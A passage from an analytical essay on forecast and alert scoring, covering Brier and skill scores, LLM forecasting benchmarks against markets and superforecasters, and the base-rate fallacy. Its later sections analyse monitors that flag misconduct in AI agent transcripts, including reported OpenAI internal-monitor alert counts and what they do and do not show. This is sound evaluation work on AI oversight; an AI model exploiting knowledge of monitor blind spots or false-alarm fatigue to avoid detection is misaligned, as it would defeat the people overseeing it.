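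which gives 0.39 for London and 0.28 for England. "X is a person" scores zero. This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's second measure on a different scale. The two claims carry 9.2 and 6.5 bits, and dividing by the 23.6 bits it takes to single out one person gives the same scores. The base rate here is a share of the people in Wikidata, who are much better known than most people.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact prompts. At each threshold, they compared the share of claims that were wrong with the share of information kept. Replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones worked better than deleting them for every model on both sets. Compared with deletion, it reduced the area under the curve of errors against information (smaller is better) by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, and by 36% for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Compared with asking the model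 to revise each doubtful claim, the average reductions were smaller, at 7% and 8%, and revision did very slightly better in one of the ten comparisons. Human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference varied by model.

The method relies on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't catch errors the model is sure of. A fixed threshold also ignores how much information each step to a vaguer answer loses. If a model is 89% sure of both "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" and 91% sure of "the United States", a 90% threshold makes it answer "the United States", losing more than eight bits of information to gain two percentage points of confidence.

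### Who sets the exchange rate

Each of these methods has to decide how much weight to give truth against detail, and no single weighting suits everyone. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that guessing is a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In Imperfect Cognitions' *Good Guesses* (2022), Dorst explains that some people who are asked where a student will go to law school will say "Yale" and others "Yale, Harvard, or Stanford", and neither guess is a mistake. A quiz player would answer "Honolulu" at 80% confidence because a wrong guess does little harm, while someone filling in an official form would rather leave the box empty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other users and applications may call for different preferences.

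Evaluators can state an acceptable error rate in advance, just as Kalai and colleagues want them to state the penalty for errors. Goren and colleagues let the user choose the rate, such as 10%. They then run the model on practice prompts, find the confidence threshold at which each claim would have become vague enough to be true, and use those results to set the threshold for new prompts. With high probability, the error rate on new prompts of the same kind should stay close to the target or below it. In their tests, the error rate was usually near the target, but it varied somewhat because the practice sets were small.

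For numerical ranges, the rate can come from the question itself. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated* and the discussion below it raise a practical difficulty. A reward for containing the truth encourages people to give very wide ranges, and nobody knows how large a reward for narrowness should be to balance it. Rewarding people when exactly 90% of their ranges are right doesn't work either, since they can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurd one. But statisticians do have a rule for this, the interval score. It charges for the width of the range, plus 2/α times the distance by which the range misses, where α is the share of misses the question allows. For 90% ranges, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20. The two UN estimates then score as follows, with lower scores better:

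| Confidence requested | "140–150" | "50–300" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 | 250 |
| 95% | 10 + 40 × 9 = 370 | 250 |

So the participants who preferred the narrow range were right if the estimates were supposed to be 90% certain and wrong if they were supposed to be 95% certain. Specifying the confidence level in the question determines which estimate is better.

Birthplaces have no such natural scale, so besides declaring a rate, the evaluator has to say how much each step from "Earth" to "Honolulu" is worth. The same essay shows how much these values depend on the question. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe" is a sensible answer to "Who will win?", but if the question is "Will Joe win or lose?", the better guess is that he will lose. Levi allowed inquirers who can't settle on one set of informational values to keep several. An evaluator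 can do something similar by publishing the whole curve of errors against information and letting readers choose their own point on it. If two models' curves cross, which model is better depends on the point the reader chooses.

An overall error target also weights every mistake equally. Under a 10% target, getting Obama's city wrong counts as much as getting his country wrong, so a user who minds country errors much more needs a separate target for them.

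## Forecasts measured against a reference forecast

A forecaster who gives a probability doesn't have to choose between a vague claim and a precise one, because "70%" already shows how sure they are. But Finley's problem remains, since anyone can score well on easy questions. G's answer in 1884 was to measure the expert by how far he outscored an ignoramus. The modern version is the skill score:

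skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who does no better than the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number.

### What a Brier score is made of

Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. Start by grouping the forecasts by the probability stated. Group *k* contains a share *wₖ* of the forecasts, all with the probability *pₖ*, and the event happened in a fraction *oₖ* of those cases. By the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, the average score in the group is

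(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² + *oₖ*(1 − *oₖ*).

Let *o* be the frequency of the event across all the forecasts. The total variance of the outcomes, *o*(1 − *o*), is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so

Σ *wₖoₖ*(1 − *oₖ*) = *o*(1 − *o*) − Σ *wₖ*(*oₖ* − *o*)².

Averaging the scores over all the groups then gives

Brier score = *o*(1 − *o*) + Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*oₖ* − *o*)²

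= uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. The reliability and resolution terms correspond to the miscalibration and resolution terms of the information score, but are measured in squared differences instead of bits. The name "reliability" is misleading, because a lower value is better.

A forecaster who always states the base rate has only one group, in which the stated probability and the observed frequency both equal *o*. Their reliability and resolution are therefore zero, and their score equals the uncertainty. With the base rate as the reference, skill is (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

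The doctors from the section on information scores show how this works. One patient in ten is ill, and the test separates patients with a 40% risk from patients with a 2.5% risk:

| Risk the doctor states | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, to everyone | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50%, to everyone | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.78 |
| 40% or 2.5%, from the test | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.25 |
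| 90% or 2.5%, from the test | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.1175 | −0.31 |

As with the information score, the doctor who says 90% loses more from overconfidence than she gains from the test. The doctor who tells every patient 50% knows as little about each one as the doctor who tells every patient 10%, yet scores far worse. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score* that no proper score can give all unskilled forecasts the same value. A forecaster can therefore get a negative skill score just from not knowing the base rate.

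(The split is exact when every forecast in a group is the same. Evaluators usually have to put similar forecasts together, such as everything from 60% to 70%, and the three parts then add up only approximately.)

### Subtracting a reference and dividing by one

An evaluator can also subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the reference forecast's. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.80, the reference is a market price that implies 0.60, and the event happens. The market's score is (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the forecaster's is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, so the forecaster gains 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the market scores 0.36 and the forecaster scores 0.64, so the forecaster loses 0.28.

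With a true probability of *q*, a market price of *b* and a forecast of *p*, the expected gain is

(*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster gains on average whenever *p* is closer to the truth than the price is. The break-even point here is *q* = 0.70. Subtracting the market's term keeps the score proper because the forecaster's report can't change that term, assuming the forecaster isn't also moving the price.

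Dividing by a number fixed in advance is also harmless, since it only changes the units. In that case, Jolliffe and Stephenson are right to call the Brier skill score strictly proper. But the score can reward misreporting when the number depends on the outcomes being forecast. Suppose nine of ten questions have resolved, one "yes" and eight "no", and a forecaster believes the tenth has a 50% chance. If it resolves "yes", the base rate is 20% and the evaluator divides by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it resolves "no", the base rate is 10% and the evaluator divides by 0.09. The same error therefore lowers the score more when the answer is "no", and the forecaster gets the best expected skill by reporting 36%.

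With a thousand questions in about the same proportions, the best report is 49.8%, which is close enough to honest. Murphy proved more generally in 1973 that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

More questions don't help if the evaluator computes a ratio for each question and averages the ratios. A forecaster who agrees with a market price of 0.60 maximizes their expected skill score by reporting 0.77, because their error is divided by the market's error, which is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. That report gives them an expected skill of 0.14 over the market, even though they know nothing beyond the price.

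### The references in use

The forecasting website Metaculus uses two references. Its baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. This is Good's 1951 reward multiplied by 100, with the same hidden assumption of even odds. Its peer score compares each forecaster with the others by averaging 100 × ln(*p*/*q*) over all of them, where *q* is the probability another forecaster gave to what happened. The peer scores on a question sum to zero if everyone forecasts for the whole time it is open.

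For a forecast of 0.80, when the market and all the other forecasters are at 0.60, the scores are:

| Score | Reference | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus baseline | Even odds | +68 | −132 |
| Metaculus peer | Other forecasters | +29 | −69 |
| Brier gain over the market | Market price | +0.12 | −0.28 |

All three subtract a reference, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so all three are proper.

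ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has to compare people and AI systems that answered different questions, so it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how the difficulty is estimated. For questions taken from prediction platforms, it is the Brier score of the market price. For questions generated from data series, such as share prices, a statistical model estimates it from how well other forecasters did.

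In March 2026 ForecastBench adopted a new headline number, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Someone who always says 50% scores 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores 100%. The score is different from the percentage of questions answered correctly. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of every question but scores only 51%.

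Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so the best report is always 0 or 1. But with ten independent questions, the best report is very close to the honest one. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index can't change the ranking.

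### Language models against the base rate

A base rate is the easiest reference to beat. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question, without search results or prices. About half of the questions resolved after 30 June 2025, and on those the scores were:

| | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
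|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.03 |
| Base rate for every question | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by more than chance would explain. The larger Qwen model didn't, and the smaller one did significantly worse than the base rate. A Brier score of 0.183 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but always forecasting the base rate would achieve about half of that improvement.

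By the dates Li and colleagues give, Opus 4.1 is the only one of the four Claude models whose training data ends before these questions, although they describe all four that way. The other three could have been trained on some of the outcomes, but they scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1, so this probably didn't help them much. The base rate is calculated from the same outcomes, but because there are 1,500 questions, this gives the reference forecast only a tiny advantage over the true long-run rate. All six models are now well out of date, and none could search the web.

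Results on KalshiBench were much worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions that closed on the exchange Kalshi in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of 0.057 against the base rate. The other four ranged from −0.41 to −0.80, with GPT-5.2 last, and Nel concluded that these four did worse than uninformed guessing.

Those negative scores are probably wrong. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, which would mean it predicted "yes" nearly every time. Only 40% of the questions resolved "yes", so its accuracy should have been about 40%, but it was 65%. GPT-5.2 must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no", which the scoring treated as confidence in "yes". The accuracy figures for DeepSeek-V3.2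 and Kimi-K2 are also inconsistent with their stated probabilities. Nel's result for Claude may well be sound, but the other results are weak evidence about whether those models could beat a base rate.

### Language models against the market price

A market price is a much harder reference to beat because it already reflects what the traders know. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared 23 models with prices on Kalshi, using 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them sports events. The models received the same search results and the current prices, and the comparison excluded forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolved. The Brier scores were 0.184 for GPT-5, 0.187 for the market and 0.219 for Llama-4-Scout. The 95% margins for GPT-5 and the market were both about 0.006, so the paper doesn't show that GPT-5 was better. GPT-5 could also have come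 close to the market's score just by copying the prices it saw.

The same experiment measured the return each model would have made by betting a dollar on every market. GPT-5 would have got back 94 cents per dollar, which is a loss but more than the other models shown. Profit depends on the price paid as well as the forecast, so profit and Brier score can rank forecasters differently.

Another test hid the prices. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The markets ran until between October 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search for news published before each forecast date. With search, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, had these skill scores against the market price:

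| Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 | −0.068 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after the market opened, but none beat it overall. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect the views of few traders, while late prices contain much more information.

Dividing by the market's score exaggerates the decline. Suppose a model's Brier score is always 0.04 worse than the market's. If the market scores 0.20, the model's skill is −0.2. If the market scores 0.05, as it might when the outcome is nearly settled, the model's skill is −0.8, because the same difference is divided by a smaller number. A table of differences would have shown more clearly how much worse the models got.

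Seven of the ten models beat the market on questions where the price was within ten points of 50%. All ten did much worse than the market where the price was above 90% or below 10%. When the price is 97%, a model without access to the market price can score only slightly better than the market but can score much worse. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the five forecasts on each market are closely related, so the smaller differences may be noise.

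### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench also compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In March 2026, the superforecasters had an overall Brier Index of 70.6%, and the best AI systems had 67.9%. Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend and expected the best AI systems to match the superforecasters around May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

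The announcement came early in that range, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had made their forecasts once, in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is sound, and the institute had listed the same caveat itself. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

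Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) reports that, as of 11 August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters 75.6. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters at 80.3 and the nearest AI at 75.8. The superforecasters' drop is odd because they had made no new forecasts.

Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, traced the drop to the index. ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, and only then takes the square root. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's throughout. In April the average difficulty was about 0.056, which gives

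(1 − √(0.056 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 80.3.

By August, harder questions had raised the average to 0.0769, and the same forecasts scored 75.6 on the index. The lead over the market, unlike the index, is comparable across dates.

The same method can be used to score a forecaster who simply copies the market. ForecastBench shows participants a market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and anyone who submitted that price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. The institute's own test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

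Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi was significantly better, by 0.022, and so were the superforecasters, by 0.017. Dominus describes the market price as the one the forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price on the due date, which was more accurate. Some of the 442 may have been as accurate as the older price.

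Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out beforehand. The argument is stronger for the superforecasters, because Cassi attracted attention by doing so well on largely the same questions.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) compared AI systems with a reference forecast that used no AI, just the market price where there was one and a historical base rate elsewhere. On 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, the reference had a Brier Index of 69.9. Murphy's own system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat it by a statistically significant 3.4 points, while Cassi, Grok 4.20 and a smaller system called Foresight didn't differ significantly from it. On market questions alone, Murphy's system was 2.3 points ahead, which could have been chance. Most of its advantage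 was on questions about data series, where the reference was a base rate.

Metaculus has newer results with human forecasts made in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, using a head-to-head score on which zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
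| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of them individually outscored every bot. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the top humans on traditional questions. Results from both ForecastBench and Metaculus are consistent with "equal", but neither yet shows a clear AI lead over the best humans, and matching the best humans is not the same as beating the market.

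### How many questions it takes

These comparisons are often inconclusive because luck on individual questions is much larger than any plausible edge. In the example with a forecast of 0.80 and a price of 0.60, the result is either +0.12 or −0.28. The two always differ by twice the distance between forecast and price, so the standard deviation of the gain on one question is

2 × |*p* − *b*| × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

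Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this to calculate how many questions a test needs. They assume that the forecaster is typically 15 points from the market and that events happen half the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the number of questions has to be about

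((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.15 / edge)².

For an edge of 0.02 this comes to 348. For an edge of 0.01 it is 1,392, and for 0.05 it is 56.

An edge of 0.02 is large. By the formula for the expected gain, a forecaster who always knew the exact probability would gain 0.02 over the market only if the market were about 14 percentage points off on every question. Smaller edges are hard to detect. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, three artificial forecasters who based their forecasts on the true probability, with some noise, gained between 0.003 and 0.005 over the market in about 350 questions, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

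The calculation somewhat overestimates how many questions are needed to detect a small edge, because it keeps the forecaster 15 points from the market whatever the edge. Someone with perfect knowledge would stay closer to a more accurate market, and their results would vary less. They would need about 620 questions to show an edge of 0.01, instead of 1,392. But the calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one election provide much less evidence than twenty about unrelated events, so a real test may need more questions.

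Subtracting a reference forecast's score on the same questions also helps correct for differences in question difficulty. Kevin Murphy found that these differences accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. Much of that variation cancels out when two forecasters answer the same questions, but otherwise the evaluator has to adjust for it. Dominus reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, the correlation between forecasters' rankings and their true ability was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

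The superforecasters' lead over the market was measured on only 57 resolved questions. Its 95% interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so their true lead could be negligible or larger than any AI system has shown.

### Judging only the surprises

If people judge forecasters only on the occasions when an extreme event occurred, the best strategy is to always predict one. Lerch and colleagues explained this problem in 2017 and called it the forecaster's dilemma. Most questions have a predictable answer, and ignoring them to look only at surprising outcomes creates the same problem.

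An alarmist doctor who tells every patient that their risk is 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better) among the patients who turn out to be ill, while a doctor who honestly reports the test results scores 0.48. Among all patients, the alarmist scores 0.73 and the honest doctor 0.0675. An economist who predicts a crash every year benefits in the same way when journalists look back after a crash to see who predicted it.

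Giving surprising outcomes extra weight, without ignoring the others, causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies each Brier score by the surprisal of the outcome. With a base rate of 10%, an event that happens gets a weight of 3.32 and one that doesn't gets 0.152. A forecaster who believes the base rate then gets the best expected score by reporting 71%. Dividing each score by the market's error on that question fails because it also gives some outcomes more weight than others.

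Subtracting surprisal does not make a score improper. The log ratio from the section on information scores, for example, is proper, and it equals the surprisal of the outcome under the prior minus its surprisal under the forecast.

Evaluators can also concentrate on hard questions if they choose them before the outcomes are known. Lee and colleagues did this by separating out the markets priced near 50%. For quantities such as rainfall or inflation, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give more weight to the range of values that matters, such as rainfall above a flood threshold. These scores still include the days when rainfall stayed below the threshold, so false alarms worsen the score of a forecaster who predicts a flood every day.

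## Alerts about rare events

Many monitoring systems, like Finley, either raise an alarm or don't, without giving a probability. When the event is rare, nearly all the alarms can be false even if the monitor is good.

Suppose a monitor reads the transcripts of AI agents, meaning the records of what the agents wrote and did. One transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct. The monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the clean ones. In a million transcripts, that gives:

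| | Misconduct | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts (0.9%) are right. Yet an alert is 90 times as likely when there is misconduct (90%) as when there isn't (1%). The base-2 logarithm of this likelihood ratio is about 6.5 bits.

Bayes' theorem explains how both can be true. In terms of odds, it says

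odds after the alert = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1/9,999) × 90 ≈ 1/111.

The odds against misconduct were 9,999 to 1 before the alert and are 111 to 1 after it. Reaching even odds would take 13.3 bits of evidence, and the alert provides about half of that. The alert is strong evidence, but misconduct was so unlikely to begin with that it is still probably a false alarm.

The 6.5 bits measure how strongly an alert points towards misconduct. A reviewer learns much less from the average alert. Under the log-ratio score, someone who forecast a 0.89% chance of misconduct after every alert would gain about 6.5 bits when the alert was right and lose 0.013 bits when it was wrong. Most alerts are wrong, so the average gain is only 0.045 bits.

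Reviewers need to know that 0.9% of alerts, or one in about 112, are real cases, so that they don't treat a flagged agent as guilty. At five minutes per transcript, they would spend about nine hours on each real case they found. Without the monitor, they would spend 833 hours reading 10,000 transcripts per case.

Someone choosing a monitor, or moving one to a new setting, needs the likelihood ratio. It stays the same when misconduct becomes more or less common, as long as the cases are similar. If one transcript in 100 contained misconduct, the same monitor's alerts would be right 48% of the time.

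If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, its alert would add another 6.5 bits, and 45% of the transcripts that both flagged would contain misconduct. But two language models reading the same transcript will often make the same mistake, so the second alert would add less.

### Axelsson's limit on false alarms

The standard reference for this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving about ten records. If ten records make one event, two of the 100,000 events each day are intrusions.

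If two of about 100,000 events a day are intrusions, a detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate affects this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

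The monitor of AI agents has the same limit. If it caught all the misconduct instead of 90%, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. If it flagged 0.1% of clean transcripts instead of 1%, the share would rise to 8.3%.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate at most half the alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would have stopped trusting the system by the time half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, but he cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

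He concluded that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect. Beznosov (2012) also taught this to security students in *Intrusion Detection*. The monitor flags 1% of clean transcripts, which sounds low, but it raises 111 false alarms for every case it catches.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Suppose the monitor judges each of an agent's actions separately and wrongly flags 1% of them. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in 63% of clean transcripts that contain 100 actions.

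### Alert counts from OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures from a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of that work, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

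If there were 20 million trajectories in total, one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that level would have been about 0.005%, 200 times lower than in the example above. There were about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can read. A monitor that flagged 1% of the 20 million trajectories would have produced about 1,300 a day.

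The counts alone don't show how many of the alerts were right, how much misconduct the monitor missed or how long the reviews took. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and found others too. This is good evidence that it catches the kind of misconduct people notice, but weaker evidence that it catches subtle misconduct, which employees are less likely to report.

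The absence of top-severity alerts is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's detection rate. Zero alerts in 20 million independent trajectories would show, with 95% confidence, that such alerts occur less than once in about 6.7 million trajectories. If the monitor catches half of the serious cases, the upper limit on their rate is about one in 3.3 million. If it catches hardly any, the lack of alerts is almost no evidence that serious cases are rare.

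### Five scores for Finley's table

Knowing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate still doesn't settle which of two monitors is better if one catches more and the other raises fewer false alarms. Finley's critics and their successors proposed several ways to combine the rates into one number. Call the hits *a*, the false alarms *b*, the misses *c* and the correct negatives *d*, and let *r* be the number of hits expected by chance. Finley's tornado forecasts then score as follows:

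| Score | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*) | 0.52 |
| Heidke | 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*) + (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*)] | 0.36 |
| Equitable threat | (*a* − *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* − *r*) | 0.22 |
| Odds ratio | *ad*/*bc* | 45 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | mutual information / entropy | 0.25 |

Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 54.9% − 2.6% = 52.3 percentage points. A forecaster who always predicts a tornado, never predicts one, or tosses a coin has an expected score of zero.

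Heidke's score measures how much the proportion of correct forecasts improves on chance, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. The equitable threat score leaves out most of the easy correct forecasts of no tornado. It measures the share of forecast or observed tornadoes that were hits, after subtracting the hits expected by chance. It always ranks forecasters in the same order as Heidke's score *H*, because it equals *H*/(2 − *H*).

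Hogan, Ferro and colleagues argue in *Equitability Revisited* that the equitable threat score is misnamed. An equitable score should give every unskilled forecast the same expected value. If one of two cases is an event and a single alert is placed at random, the score is 1 when the alert lands on the event and −1/3 when it doesn't, so the average is 1/3 instead of zero. The problem matters much less in large samples.

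The odds ratio is the odds of an alarm when there is a tornado divided by the odds of an alarm when there isn't. It equals the likelihood ratio of an alarm multiplied by how many times more likely silence is without a tornado than with one. For Finley's forecasts these are 21 and 2.16, so the odds ratio is about 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, wrongly presents this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast will be a hit, but most of Finley's tornado forecasts were false alarms.

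*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) recommends the odds ratio partly because it is easy to test whether a score could be due to chance. The odds ratio for Finley's tornado forecasts has a 95% range of about 25 to 82, so he clearly had some skill, but 51 tornadoes are too few to show precisely how much. The odds ratio's main weakness is that it becomes infinite if there are no misses, however many false alarms there are. A monitor that caught every case but also flagged half of all clean transcripts would get the best possible score.

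The last row of the table divides the mutual information, 0.032 bits per forecast, by the initial uncertainty, or entropy, of 0.131 bits. *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) proposed this ratio as a single score for intrusion detectors. A detector scores higher the more its alarms and silences help to separate attacks from normal traffic.

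Randomly dropping tornado forecasts would have improved Finley's accuracy but none of the five scores. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin each time he was about to forecast a tornado, and dropping the forecast if the coin landed tails. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, while Peirce's score would have halved and the odds ratio would have fallen to 28.

The scores can still disagree with each other and with the share of correct alerts. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors when one event in 100,000 is an attack:

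| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 1% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Alerts that are right | 0.49% | 0.70% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 495 | 700 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The second detector's alerts are better evidence, but it misses 30 times as many attacks. Anyone who looked only at the alerts would choose the second detector, because neither the share of alerts that are correct nor their likelihood ratio fully reflects missed attacks.

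### How the scores change as events become rarer

The monitor of AI agents shows how differently the scores depend on the base rate. This table keeps its hit rate at 90% and its false-alarm rate at 1%:

| Misconduct | Alerts that are right | Peirce | Odds ratio | Heidke | Equitable threat | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.89 | 891 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.89 | 891 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 37% |
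| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.89 | 891 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 26% |

As an event becomes rarer, with the hit rate and false-alarm rate held fixed, Peirce's score and the odds ratio don't change, because they depend only on those two rates. Heidke's score and the equitable threat score fall almost to zero as false alarms increasingly outnumber hits. The share of uncertainty removed falls more slowly.

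A stable score is useful for tracking a monitor over time. If Heidke's score drops, the monitor may have got worse, or the agents may have behaved better that month. But a stable score doesn't show how many of the alerts a reviewer receives will be false. A Peirce score of 0.89 looks excellent, even when only one alert in 11,000 is right.

Meteorologists disagree about whether Peirce's score suits rare events. *Forecast verification* warns that the score depends too heavily on the hit rate when events are rare. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that it is the only existing score that suits rare and severe events. One of their reasons is that forecasters try to match their forecasts to the world, so a score should take what happened as fixed and measure how well the forecasts fit it. Doolittle joked in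 1885 that taking the forecasts as fixed instead would suit a djinn who could make tornadoes happen where he had predicted them.

Their other main reason is that missing a disaster is usually worse than a false alarm. They compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Heidke's score is 0.62 for both, but Peirce's is 0.82 for the first and 0.50 for the second. (The two didn't face the same events, since one had six and the other ten, but the formulas do treat the errors differently.)

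I agree that misses should usually be penalized more than false alarms, but Peirce's score sets the relative penalty from the base rate alone. In Finley's table, one more miss lowers the score as much as 54 more false alarms. For the monitor of AI agents, one more miss lowers it as much as 9,999 more false alarms. Suppose a looser setting raised the monitor's hit rate from 90% to 99.5% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. Peirce's score would rise slightly, from 0.89 to 0.895, but reviewers would get about 90,000 more false alarms per million transcripts to catch nine or ten more real cases.

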